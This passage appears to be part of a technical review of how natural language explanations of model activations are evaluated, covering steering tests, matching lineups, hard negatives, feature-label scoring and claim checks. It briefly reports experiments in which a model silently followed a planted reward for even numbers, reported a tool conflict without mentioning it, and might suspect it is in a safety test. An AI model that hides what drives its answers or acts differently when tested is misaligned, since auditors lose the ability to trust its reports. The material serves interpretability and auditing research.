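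Šekrst and Geld consider an explanation faithful if the model's internal state plays the role that the explanation gives it, which can be tested by changing the state and observing the model. Their standard example comes from Anthropic. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the substitution should not have had this effect.

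Šekrst and Geld are right that nothing in the loss compares a claim about the model's plans with the model's later behaviour. But they go too far when they conclude that the score is completely insensitive to characterising claims, because they also accept that such claims can change the reconstruction. If removing a claim makes the reconstruction worse, its wording has at least some connection to the activation. This is weak support for the claim, and the model could still be using the activation for something else.

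Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat the score as proof either, and they check their findings with other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that those methods are hardest to use in the cases where auditors most need them, because nobody can directly observe whether a production model has a hidden objective.

### Steering the model with an edited explanation

One of those other methods uses the reconstructor itself, and it is the natural reply to the claim that NLAs only identify states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, in which the explanation at the end of the first line suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited that explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two estimates, and the researchers subtracted the first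 from the second to get a difference Δ. They then added this direction to the model's real activation h at the line break:

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With α at 0.5 or above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as a line ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

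Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse". In Haiku, the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

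Adding a direction built from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt told Opus 4.6 that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited its explanations so that even numbers were penalised instead, and steered the model with the difference at one token of the system prompt. This increased odd answers more than steering with a random direction did, even though the edit had only replaced "reward" with "penalty". However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

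Šekrst and Geld accept both results but deny that they validate the reconstruction score. The edited words led the reconstructor to a different region, and the researchers learned what that region does by steering the model and reading its answers. A wrong description of the same region would have scored just as well. Šekrst and Geld also suggest that the direction added in the reward experiment may act like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. In that case, the model's response doesn't show that it already held a belief about rewards.

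The steering formula is another reason to keep the two tests separate. It divides Δ by its own length, so an edit that barely moves the reconstruction produces a steering vector as large as one from an edit that moves it a lot. Denamganaï found that changing one token moved the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees on average. An edit that small could still steer the model, even though the token had contributed almost nothing to the FVE.

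Šekrst and Geld nevertheless recommend this procedure for checking individual claims. The researcher edits one characterising claim and compares the reconstructions from the original and edited text. If they are the same, the researcher marks the claim as unverified. If they differ, the researcher steers the model with the difference and checks whether it behaves as the edited claim predicts.

This works best for claims that predict something definite, as "rabbit" predicts a rhyme. It is harder to apply to the claim that a model suspects it is in a safety test. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state tracking how artificial a prompt looks would respond the same way as suspicion to Anthropic's manipulations, such as making the prompts more realistic. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need a case in which they predict different behaviour.

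## Testing whether a reader can match an explanation to its instance

In a matching test, a reader sees an explanation and several candidate instances, and picks the one the explainer was describing. If the test is well designed, a reader who succeeds more often than chance must be getting information about the instance from the explanation. The researcher's choice of candidates determines which differences the explanation has to capture.

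### Setting up the test

The researcher first chooses a reader. People make sense if the explanations are meant for people, but they are slow and expensive, so most studies use a language model. A reader that trained alongside the explainer may have learned its habits, such as writing "dental clinic" for the brewery, and will then do better than a reader that didn't.

The researcher also chooses the candidates the reader sees, which may be passages, activations, or possible answers to a question about a passage. A reader may be able to pick the right one from the candidates alone, for instance if the right passage is usually the longest, so the test is worth repeating without the explanation. A reader who still beats chance is using clues in the candidates. Some readers also favour whichever option comes first, and varying the order corrects for this.

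The researcher must also choose the number of candidates and the distractors, which are the wrong candidates. With N candidates, a random guess is right 1/N of the time, so choosing correctly 60% of the time is much more impressive with forty candidates than with two. The simplest score is the share of correct choices. If the reader is a language model, the researcher can instead use the probability it assigns to the correct candidate, which distinguishes a confident choice from a near-guess.

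The table shows how often a reader who takes words at face value would identify the right passage using each imaginary explainer's text. If several passages fit equally well, the reader guesses among them.

| Explainer | All eight passages | Two passages, different topics | Two passages, same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Topic-only | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Random-detail | 25% | 100% | 50% |
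| True-detail | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False-detail | 25% | 100% | 50% |

"Topic-only" narrows eight passages to four, so the reader picks the correct passage a quarter of the time. "Random-detail" and "False-detail" do no better, because their details match none of the passages and the reader can use only the topic.

### Easy and hard distractors

When the two passages have different topics, four of the five explainers get full marks, so the test doesn't distinguish a bare topic from an exact description. Drawing distractors at random from a large collection causes much the same problem. If the collection covered 100 topics equally, an explainer that named only the topic would score about 96% in a ten-way test, because most sets of candidates would contain no other text on that topic. With 1,000 candidates, about ten would share the topic, and the score would drop to about 10%.

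High scores on ten-way tests are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the candidates were. Lek and colleagues had a model read an NLA explanation and choose the passage's true continuation from ten options. With the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the model chose correctly 96.6 to 99.0% of the time. If the other nine continuations came from unrelated documents, an explanation that conveyed only the passage's topic would usually have been enough.

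*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. The test used vectors for 334 known concepts. GPT-5.6 Sol read eight texts that a tool had produced from a vector, then tried to pick the vector's concept from ten options. It succeeded 92.8% of the time with NLA explanations and 95.8% of the time with a new tool that writes example passages instead of descriptions, but the difference was not significant.

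The controls give context for such figures. The reader chose correctly 99.4% of the time when given real texts about the concept, so it was capable of the task. It chose correctly 19.5% of the time with texts from an untrained version of the new tool, and never with texts written for a different concept. Coarse matching is a reasonable aim here, since someone studying a steering vector mainly wants to know which concept it represents.

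A hard negative is a distractor that resembles the right answer except in the detail being tested. The best hard negatives depend on how people will use the explanations. If an auditor wants to know whether a model suspects it is in a safety test, the distractors should come from similar prompts that raised no suspicion. If they came from prompts about cookery, a correct match would show only that the explainer can recognise a safety test.

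Hard negatives are more difficult to build than random ones. A distractor has to be wrong, but a description of one conversation may happen to fit another. The distractor must also differ from the correct explanation in meaning, because otherwise a reader could reject it for clumsy wording.

The test may also be unfair to the verbalizer. Denamganaï points out that a verbalizer receives only the activation, not the distractors, so it can't include a detail specifically to rule one of them out. A wrong choice shows that the text omitted or obscured a detail that would have distinguished the right instance, but the activation may still contain that detail. An activation oracle, which answers questions, might have supplied it if asked.

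### Questions about pairs of similar texts

Lek and colleagues illustrate their hard negatives with the sentences "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", which have the same words but give different answers to "Who lent the book?" An explanation that mentions only that a book was lent does not help answer this question.

The real test used 658 pairs of similarly worded texts, found by searching 12 datasets. Each pair had a question written for it whose answer differs between the two texts. An NLA explained the activation at the end of each text. The reader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then received the question, the two possible answers and one explanation, but neither text.

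Their score, hard-negative separation, compares the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer y in two situations. In one it has the explanation of the right text, z_matched, and in the other it has the explanation of the paired text, z_hard:

separation = log [ p(y | z_matched) / p(y | z_hard) ]

If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the separation is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. If both explanations say only that someone lent a book, the probabilities are equal and the separation is 0.

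Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models. Separation was roughly 0.6 to 1.1 nats after the warm start and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within the first few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The explanations therefore conveyed information beyond the general subject, and training increased the amount.

They also split the separation into a gain from the right explanation and a harm from the wrong one, by comparing each with the reader's probability when it has no explanation:

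gain = log p(y | z_matched) − log p(y | no explanation)

harm = log p(y | no explanation) − log p(y | z_hard)

Without an explanation, the reader was at chance on every pair, so p(y | no explanation) was 0.5. In the example, raising the probability of y from 0.5 to 0.8 is a gain of 0.47 nats, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 is a harm of 0.92 nats.

| | After warm start | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
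| Gain from the right explanation | 0.19–0.29 nats | 0.31–0.49 nats |
| Harm from the wrong explanation | 0.44–0.83 nats | 0.91–1.86 nats |

Most of the separation comes from harm, meaning that an explanation of one sentence leads the reader to the wrong answer for the other. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because an explanation of "Bob lent Alice a book" should lead the reader to answer "Bob".

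The gain and the harm also come from the same probabilities, because each text in a pair serves as the hard negative for the other. Suppose an explanation leads the reader to give probability q to the correct answer for its own text. The explanation then adds log (q / 0.5) to the gain for that text and log (0.5 / (1 − q)) to the harm for the other. The harm term is larger whenever q differs from 0.5, and it has no upper limit, while the gain term can't exceed log 2 (0.69 nats, or 1 bit). Raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.1 nats to the gain and 2.3 nats to the harm, so a few very confident answers can dominate the total.

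The gain is therefore the better measure of how much the reader learned. Each question takes 1 bit to answer, and the explanations supplied an average of 0.27 to 0.42 bits after the warm start and 0.45 to 0.71 bits later in training. Late in training, the same three NLAs let a reader pick the right continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time, so an explanation can be nearly sufficient for the ten-way choice and still leave considerable doubt about who lent the book.

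### One true description among false ones

Denamganaï's study from October 2026 used even closer distractors, which differed from an NLA's explanation by as little as one word. It covered 40 conversations and one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B.

Here the reader has the activation h and must choose among descriptions of it. A lineup consists of the NLA's own explanation and up to eight wrong descriptions. The reader is built from the NLA's reconstructor, which turns each candidate description c into an estimated activation AR(c). The candidate's score is the cosine similarity between the estimate and the real activation:

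score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

Denamganaï reports the lineup AUC, the share of wrong descriptions that score below the NLA's explanation, averaged over conversations. Random scoring would give an expected AUC of 50% with any number of candidates, whereas the probability of picking the best candidate at random would fall as the lineup grew.

In the easy version, the wrong descriptions were the NLA's explanations of other conversations. The right explanation won all 320 comparisons. In a separate test, the reader had one explanation and the activations from all 40 conversations, and picked the right activation 95% of the time.

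For the hard version, another Qwen model rewrote each explanation to make one, two or four of its claims false, while keeping 96 to 98% of the original tokens. Many of these edits didn't change the meaning, such as replacing "benefits" with "advantages". A judge model confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of the one-claim edits, and Denamganaï used only confirmed edits in the main results.

The original explanation won 60.2% of comparisons against descriptions with one false claim. With only 35 conversations, the 95% interval is 47% to 73%, so chance could explain the result. Adding more false claims did not clearly increase the win rate, which ranged from 56% to 64% across the three versions.

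The change from "trademark" to "copyright" described earlier was one of these edits. On average, the edits barely increased the reconstruction's error, whereas substituting the explanation of a different conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. Small edits move the reconstruction almost at right angles to its existing error, so its distance from the real activation hardly changes.

Denamganaï also repeated the 40-way test with the falsified descriptions. The reader found the right activation 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% with the originals. So an explainer could include a false claim in every explanation without visibly changing its retrieval score.

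The original description beat fluent false descriptions 10 to 15 percentage points more often than it beat mechanical word swaps that changed the same number of words, although only one of the three differences was significant at the 5% level, and only just (p = 0.048). Before the experiment, Denamganaï had predicted the opposite, that the fluent false descriptions would be harder to reject. Six different ways of swapping a single word all gave results between 48% and 51%.

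This is some evidence that the reader responds weakly to whether a claim is true. But inserting an unrelated word doesn't always make a claim false, so the swaps were an imperfect test and left the reader with less to detect. We can also conclude little from this about whether fluency misleads people, since this reader compares vectors and fluent prose has no obvious way to bias that comparison.

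### Converting accuracy into bits

Fano's inequality turns the accuracy of a matching test into a minimum amount of information. If N candidates are equally likely and the reader is wrong with probability e, then

I(X; Z) ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂ (N − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e). The reader begins with log₂ N bits of uncertainty. After it makes a choice, the uncertainty that remains is whether the choice is right, which is at most h(e) bits, and, if it is wrong, which of the other N − 1 candidates is correct.

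At 95% accuracy among 40 activations, the explanations carried at least log₂ 40 − h(0.05) − 0.05 × log₂ 39 ≈ 5.32 − 0.29 − 0.26 ≈ 4.8 bits about which conversation they described. The true figure could be higher because a reader may overlook information in the text. This method works for long explanations that never repeat, for which counting strings gives a meaningless answer.

This minimum is uncertain because the sample is small. Choosing correctly for 38 of 40 conversations (95%) is compatible with a long-run accuracy as low as about 83%, which would lower the minimum to about 3.8 bits.

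A test with 40 candidates also can't demonstrate more than 5.3 bits, but a larger pool can. Denamganaï cites earlier work by Sviatoslav Chalnev on a similar tool, whose descriptions retrieved the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. By the same inequality, those descriptions carried at least 9.3 bits. Chalnev still concluded that the result mostly confirmed that the training cycle worked, and did not show that the descriptions were good.

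The number of bits doesn't show what the information is about. If the 40 conversations had 40 different subjects, an explainer that only named the subject would supply all 5.3 bits, but it wouldn't help a reader tell whether the user had asked about trademarks or copyright.

### How much the lineup result can support

Denamganaï concludes that the NLA's explanations identify an activation but barely distinguish a true account of it from a false one. The first claim is well supported for this NLA, but there is less evidence for the second.

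The study tested one NLA with one random seed, and its lineups were often incomplete. With one false claim, 119 of the 320 places for wrong descriptions were empty. A larger study could show whether the 60.2% accuracy is better than chance. If the accuracy and the variation between conversations stayed the same, about 60 conversations would be enough.

A more serious problem is that Denamganaï assumes the NLA's own explanation is true. Lek and colleagues judged more than 90% of the released Qwen NLA's claims to be unsupported or contradicted by the source text. If the NLA had written "trademark" about a conversation on patents, changing the word to "copyright" would replace one false claim with another, and even an ideal reader would have no reason to prefer the original. If only one in five of the altered claims had originally been true, an ideal reader would win about 60% of the comparisons,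 as the study found. The altered claims may well have been more reliable than average, but we can't tell from the study whether the result came from an insensitive reader or an unreliable explanation.

Denamganaï argues that if the reconstructor can't tell the descriptions apart, a human monitor probably can't either, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and has access to the real activation. However, cosine similarity may miss some of the information in the reconstructor's output. In another of Denamganaï's experiments, the cosine score separated original explanations from cosmetically altered ones only 53% of the time, while a small trained classifier using the same reconstructor did so 90% of the time. Nobody has yet tried the classifier on the false-claim lineups. If it does well there, the reconstructor's output contains information about the false claim that the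 cosine score misses.

The reader's task also differs from a monitor's. A monitor has the explanation and must infer what is true of an activation it can't see. In the lineup, the explanation is one of the candidates, and the reader compares each candidate with the activation. The test therefore measures how sensitive the reconstructor is to a small falsehood. This is useful for understanding the training reward, which depends on the same reconstructor, but it is only indirect evidence about what a person could learn from reading the explanation.

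Denamganaï has not yet run a comparison with a model that reads the transcript, which is an obvious one to make because all of the false claims were about the conversation.

### Detection scores for feature labels

A feature label describes a pattern across many texts, so in the usual test, called detection scoring, a judge model uses the label to decide which texts the feature fires in. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for example, gave the judge a label and 100 texts. The feature fired in 50 of them, chosen to range from weak to strong activations, and did not fire in the other 50. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge assessed only certain highlighted words. Writing labels for 540 features cost about $5, and scoring them cost about $45.

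Detection scoring can miss labels that are too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but whose label also covers "2001". Bills and colleagues had scored such labels on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random ones will contain it, so the label can get a perfect score even though it is wrong for half of what it covers.

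Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the highest-scoring labels from that project more strictly. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put them in sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and checked whether the label covered it. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday.

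On average, the neurons fired on about 64% of what their labels covered (a precision of 0.64), and the labels covered about half of what made the neurons fire (a recall of 0.50). Labels with higher original scores were hardly any better, with a correlation of 0.1, though all 300 labels had original scores of at least 0.8, and this narrow range may have weakened the correlation. The labels are old, and newer methods produce better ones, but random negatives are a weak test of any label.

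A label can also be too narrow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe 512 features using either corpus passages or examples generated by their new tool. A judge recognised 71% of the passages in which the feature fired when using the corpus-based descriptions, but only 38% when using those based on generated examples. The latter led to fewer false alarms. The generated examples were less varied, so the descriptions were specific but missed much of what the features respond to. A test using only strong, typical activations might not have revealed this.

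### Telling a feature from its neighbours

McCann, who counted how often human-written labels recur, argues that detection scoring can't show when several features share a label. If two features have the same label and fire in the same test texts, the judge sees the same evidence and the correct answers are the same, so the scores must be equal. A label such as "plural nouns" could score 0.95 for one feature and also for a hundred others.

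McCann's conclusion is broader than the proof, which assumes that the features fire in the same texts. Features that share a label may also fire in different texts, and detection scoring would reflect the difference if the test included those texts. Suppose one "plural nouns" feature fires on animals and another on tools. If the negatives for the first feature included texts about hammers and chisels, a judge relying on the label would accept them and the score would fall, but random negatives seldom include such texts.

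McCann's proposed discrimination score builds these cases into the test. For a feature f, the researcher finds the k features that most often fire in the same texts as f. For each such neighbour g, the researcher samples pairs of texts, with t⁺ a text in which f fires and g doesn't, and t⁻ a text in which g fires and f doesn't. The judge sees only f's label and estimates the probability J(t) that f fires in each text. The score is the share of pairs that it puts in the right order, averaged over the neighbours:

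discrimination = (1/k) Σ P[ J(t⁺) > J(t⁻) ]

Given the label "plural nouns", the judge would find "the horses" and "the hammers" equally likely, so it would score about 50%. Given "plural nouns for animals", it would get nearly every pair right.

The formula gives no credit when the judge assigns both texts the same probability, so a vague label could score below 50% unless the researcher counts ties as half. If two features always fire together, no text separates them and the score is undefined. Such features may be duplicates, in which case sharing a label is not an error. McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, and estimates that this costs about 32 times as much as a detection score. But this requires 64 judgements per feature, fewer than the 100 in the detection test described above, so the judging need not cost more.

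McCann proposed the score without running it, but other papers from 2026 include related tests. *SAEExplainer* compared labels directly, without asking a reader to match them to texts. The collision rate, which reflects how often dissimilar features get similar labels, was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for labels written by Claude and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's own labels. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* uses a five-way matching test. A judge sees a sentence with its most strongly activating token marked and must choose the right description from five, each for a different component of the model. If two of those components had the same description, the judge could only guess between them.

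Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to McCann's proposal by running detection scoring both with random negatives and with texts in which a feature with a similar direction fires. Their main experiments raise a separate problem, that the features themselves can be accidents of training. They trained several sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. About 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model's predictions had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A label could therefore separate one of these features perfectly from its neighbours and still describe a feature that would not appear in the next training run.

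## Checking whether the specific details are true

A reader can match an explanation to the right passage even when half its content is false, as the dental clinic in "False-detail" showed. To find out whether its statements are true, a researcher has to check each one against something independent of the explainer, usually the text the target model was processing.

### How a claim check works

Lek and colleagues adapt a procedure from tools that check facts in long AI-written answers. A judge model receives the explanation and the source text up to the token that produced the activation. It splits the explanation into single claims and labels each one supported if the source states or implies it, contradicted if it is incompatible with the source, or unsupported if the source doesn't settle it. The judge must quote its evidence when it labels a claim supported or contradicted.

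The quotations make it harder for the judge to invent evidence, but the judge can call a claim unsupported without quoting anything. If it overlooks a relevant line in a long source, it will probably choose that label, so the count of unsupported claims may be somewhat too high.

The main result is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, which Lek and colleagues call assertion risk. They also measure how much of the text those claims occupy. Researchers should report separate rates for broad themes, named entities and finer details such as quotations, because explainers are much more reliable about some of these than others.

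For the brewery passage, the judge would split "Trademark advice about a brewery's name" into the claims that the text gives trademark advice and that the advice is about a brewery's name. "Trademark advice about a dental clinic" also contains two claims, but only the one about trademarks is true.

| Explainer | Claims supported | Details supported | Information about the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
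| Constant | 100% | No details | 0 bits |
| Topic-only | 100% | No details | 1 bit |
| Random-detail | 50% | 0% | 1 bit |
| True-detail | 100% | 100% | 3 bits |
| False-detail | 50% | 0% | 3 bits |

"Constant" gets a perfect score because its only claim is true of every passage. Padding an explanation with such claims also raises its score. If "False-detail" added the sentence from "Constant" to each of its explanations, the share of its claims that are true would rise from one half to two thirds, but a reader would learn nothing more.

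*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles released for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to disprove, and confidently made things up when pushed to be specific. Checking only whether claims are true would favour the vague answers.

The check therefore needs to be paired with a measure of content. One way to combine the two is to discard every claim the judge doesn't support and calculate the surprisal of the rest. "True-detail" then gets 3 bits, "Constant" gets 0, and the other three get 1 bit each for naming the topic.

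### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a claim check on their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, using text like that in pretraining data. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims that could be verified against the text, judged whether each was true, and classified it by level of detail. They describe this judge as generally reliable, though it sometimes put claims in the wrong category. Zhang and Turner give the resulting rates:

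| Level | Example | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims, such as the citation of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, were still related to the passage. The explanations also generally agreed with the active sparse autoencoder features, but these features tend to represent broad concepts, so they can't confirm the more specific claims.

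In this NLA's explanations, a stated theme is more likely true than not, but a name or quotation is probably wrong unless something else supports it. About a third of the themes were also unsupported, so even a broad claim needs checking if much depends on it.

### Repetition and deletion as clues

An auditor often can't check a claim against the source, because the claim is about what the model is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of reliability that don't require the source. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims made at the final token also appeared at earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

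The researchers rely on repetition in their audits. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not earlier, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The explanations also suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate analysis of its features supported this.

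Repetition has some weaknesses as a test of whether a claim is true. A passage usually keeps the same subject for ten tokens, so explanations will repeat themes more than details, and themes are also true more often. A researcher would have to compare claims at the same level of detail to learn whether repetition adds any evidence. Repetition can also come from a template. "Constant" gives the same sentence at every position, and an explainer with a false stock phrase would repeat that phrase too. A repeated claim deserves extra credence only if it is rarer in explanations of other passages.

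The evidence also comes entirely from claims about the input text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. Repetition may be just as good a guide to whether claims about deception or planning are true, but that is an extrapolation.

They also used the reconstructor to test claims, deleting them one at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Results for individual transcripts were noisy, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. Denamganaï reached a similar conclusion from lineups in which the reconstructor barely preferred an explanation to a copy with one claim falsified.

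### Informative text that is mostly unsupported

Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They also gave another model only the explanation and asked it questions about the source text. These covered properties such as the text's topic, sentiment, tense or language, or whether it contained a particular name.

| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of text in those claims | Writing defects per explanation |
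|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% | 2.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% | 1.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% | 1.78 |

In every case, at least three-quarters of the claims lacked support, yet the reader model answered about four in five questions correctly. The questions had between 2 and 14 possible answers, so guessing would have got some right, but far fewer than 80%.

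These results are compatible because a few true claims can answer many questions. Suppose an explanation correctly identifies a passage as a French restaurant review and then gives four wrong details about the chef. Then 67 to 80% of the explanation's claims are false, depending on how the judge splits the first statement, but a reader can still answer questions about the passage's topic and language.

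False details can be informative too. One source text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a man with the stage name Jonn Hart. The Qwen explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The judge marked these invented names as contradicted by the source, but a reader could correctly infer from them that the text includes somebody's real name, and "Ellzell" resembles the right surname.

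The harm from the false claims therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. These explanations could be used as they are to sort thousands of conversations by subject, but nearly every name in them would mislead someone trying to identify the person a model was representing internally.

Unsupported claims were less common for the larger target models, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 may do better still. Its rates by level imply that between 36% and 76% of its claims were unsupported, depending on the mix of themes and details. This comparison is rough because the judges and texts were different.

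### Gist in the activation, guesses in the text

The false details may arise because the activation doesn't contain the true ones. Dingeto tested this on the released Qwen NLA by training probes, which are linear models that predict a given fact from an activation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect, the probes scored about 6% for specific facts and 18% for the gist of the text. Averaging activations over many positions raised the gist score to about 50%. Specific facts were no easier to read at any layer from 16 to 27.

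A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so Dingeto also tried the model's own output layer, which turns activations into predictions of the next token. He tested it on 316 false claims for which the true answer was a single token. When applied to activations from the layer the NLA reads, it ranked the true answer among its top 50 tokens for only 0.6% of the claims. At layer 27 this rose to 10.1%, so reading a later layer would recover some of the missing facts but not most of them.

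A verbalizer may state a fact that isn't in the activation instead of leaving it out, and Dingeto's experiments with small models suggest why. In his artificial stories, the character's later activity and the ending came after the point where he read the activation, so the activation couldn't contain them. The verbalizer had learned from complete descriptions that followed a template with a slot for each detail. It filled in both details anyway, and was right no more often than chance.

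Chalnev reports similar results for the related tool mentioned earlier, in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. The tool's outputs were often plausible, but they lost a great deal of information and were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

Dingeto found that the reconstruction detectably depended on 2% of the specific claims. He changed each of 1,517 claims to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. One editing model he tried often rewrote more than the target claim, which made the reconstruction appear about seven times as dependent on the claims as it was. He therefore used another model, whose edits changed only the target claim 99% of the time. He calls 2% a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, it detected the topic only 28% of the time.

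*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a 2026 blog post, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The blogger trained an NLA on Qwen3.6-27B, and a judge found about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations unsupported. Replacing all of these in an explanation with others of the same kind reduced FVE by 0.22 on average. Rewriting the topics and descriptions of style while keeping the specifics reduced it by only 0.07. For Anthropic's released NLAs, the reductions were 0.39 and 0.10.

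Dingeto changed one claim at a time, so the rest of the explanation could make up for it, whereas the blogger changed all the specifics together. The blogger's replacements could also change the gist. In one example, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment", which suggests a text about payments instead of maps, and the reconstruction collapsed. Both results make sense if the reconstructor uses specific names mainly as clues to the subject. "Bing Maps" would then be a short way to indicate mapping software, even if the passage never mentioned Bing.

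### Whether training makes explanations worse

Lek and colleagues also followed the three NLAs that they trained themselves (for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B) through reinforcement learning. They tracked assertion risk R and the number of writing defects per explanation D, and combined them in one index:

I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

Here t is the training step and 0 is the end of the warm start, so the index begins at 1. The index rose along with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. Two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to come with these faults.

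The index also reflects writing quality more than truth. Assertion risk rose by at most 11 percentage points, about a sixth of its starting value, while writing defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation, at least three-quarters of their starting value. By a rough calculation from these figures, writing defects account for at least four-fifths of the rise in the index.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw the writing get worse, so there is no real disagreement on that point. Lek and colleagues had a judge read each explanation without the source and flag unclear wording, contradictory statements, and repetition or filler. The three names given for Jonn Hart counted as a contradiction.

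Listing incompatible guesses may help the reconstructor, because an estimate based on several near misses could be closer to the activation than one based on a single wrong name. This would fit the earlier finding that removing contradictory claims reduces FVE. It would also connect the writing defects to the false claims, since at most one of three incompatible names can be right.

The decline depends partly on the training setup. Anthropic's version calculates the reward from the logarithm of the reconstruction error. In informal experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing the logarithm produced substantially better writing at the same FVE, though training was slower.

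Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims, which they took as evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage such claims. But Lek and colleagues found that the rate increased, as did Zhang and Turner.

One possible reason is that Anthropic studied Claude models, while the other two groups studied open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The warm starts also differed, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for the Claude NLAs and a much smaller Qwen model wrote them for Lek and colleagues.

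Each group also used a different judge, which can greatly change the measured error rate. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the released Qwen NLA's claims were unsupported or contradicted, whereas Dingeto reports a false-claim rate of 75% with his own judge and texts. That gap is larger than any change Lek and colleagues saw during training. Using one judge throughout a training run avoids most of this problem, but if the judge makes many mistakes, they could still hide a small trend.

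Different definitions could cause the disagreement even if all the judges were perfect. Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the source doesn't show whether it is true. Zhang and Turner told their judge to skip such claims and to give partial credit for partly true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered only verifiable claims. If training led an NLA to add unverifiable claims, the rate measured by Lek and colleagues would rise, while Anthropic's could stay flat.

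Similarly, the mix of claims affects the overall share that is supported. For Opus 4.6, themes are supported 64% of the time and details 24% of the time. If half the claims are themes and half details, 44% of all claims are supported. If training reduces the share of themes to a quarter, the figure falls to 34%, even though neither kind of claim has become less reliable. Scoring checkpoints from both the Claude and the open NLAs with the same judge, and reporting each level of detail separately, would show which of these reasons matters most.

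### Claims about text that comes next

A claim can be missing from the source because it is about text the model predicts will come next. Such claims are especially likely in NLA explanations, because Anthropic generated the warm-start summaries by asking which features a language model would use to predict the next text. For example, the summary of a passage about Korean court politics included a prediction that the coming account of a cabinet meeting would contain dialogue. The passage ends before the meeting, so it can't support that prediction.

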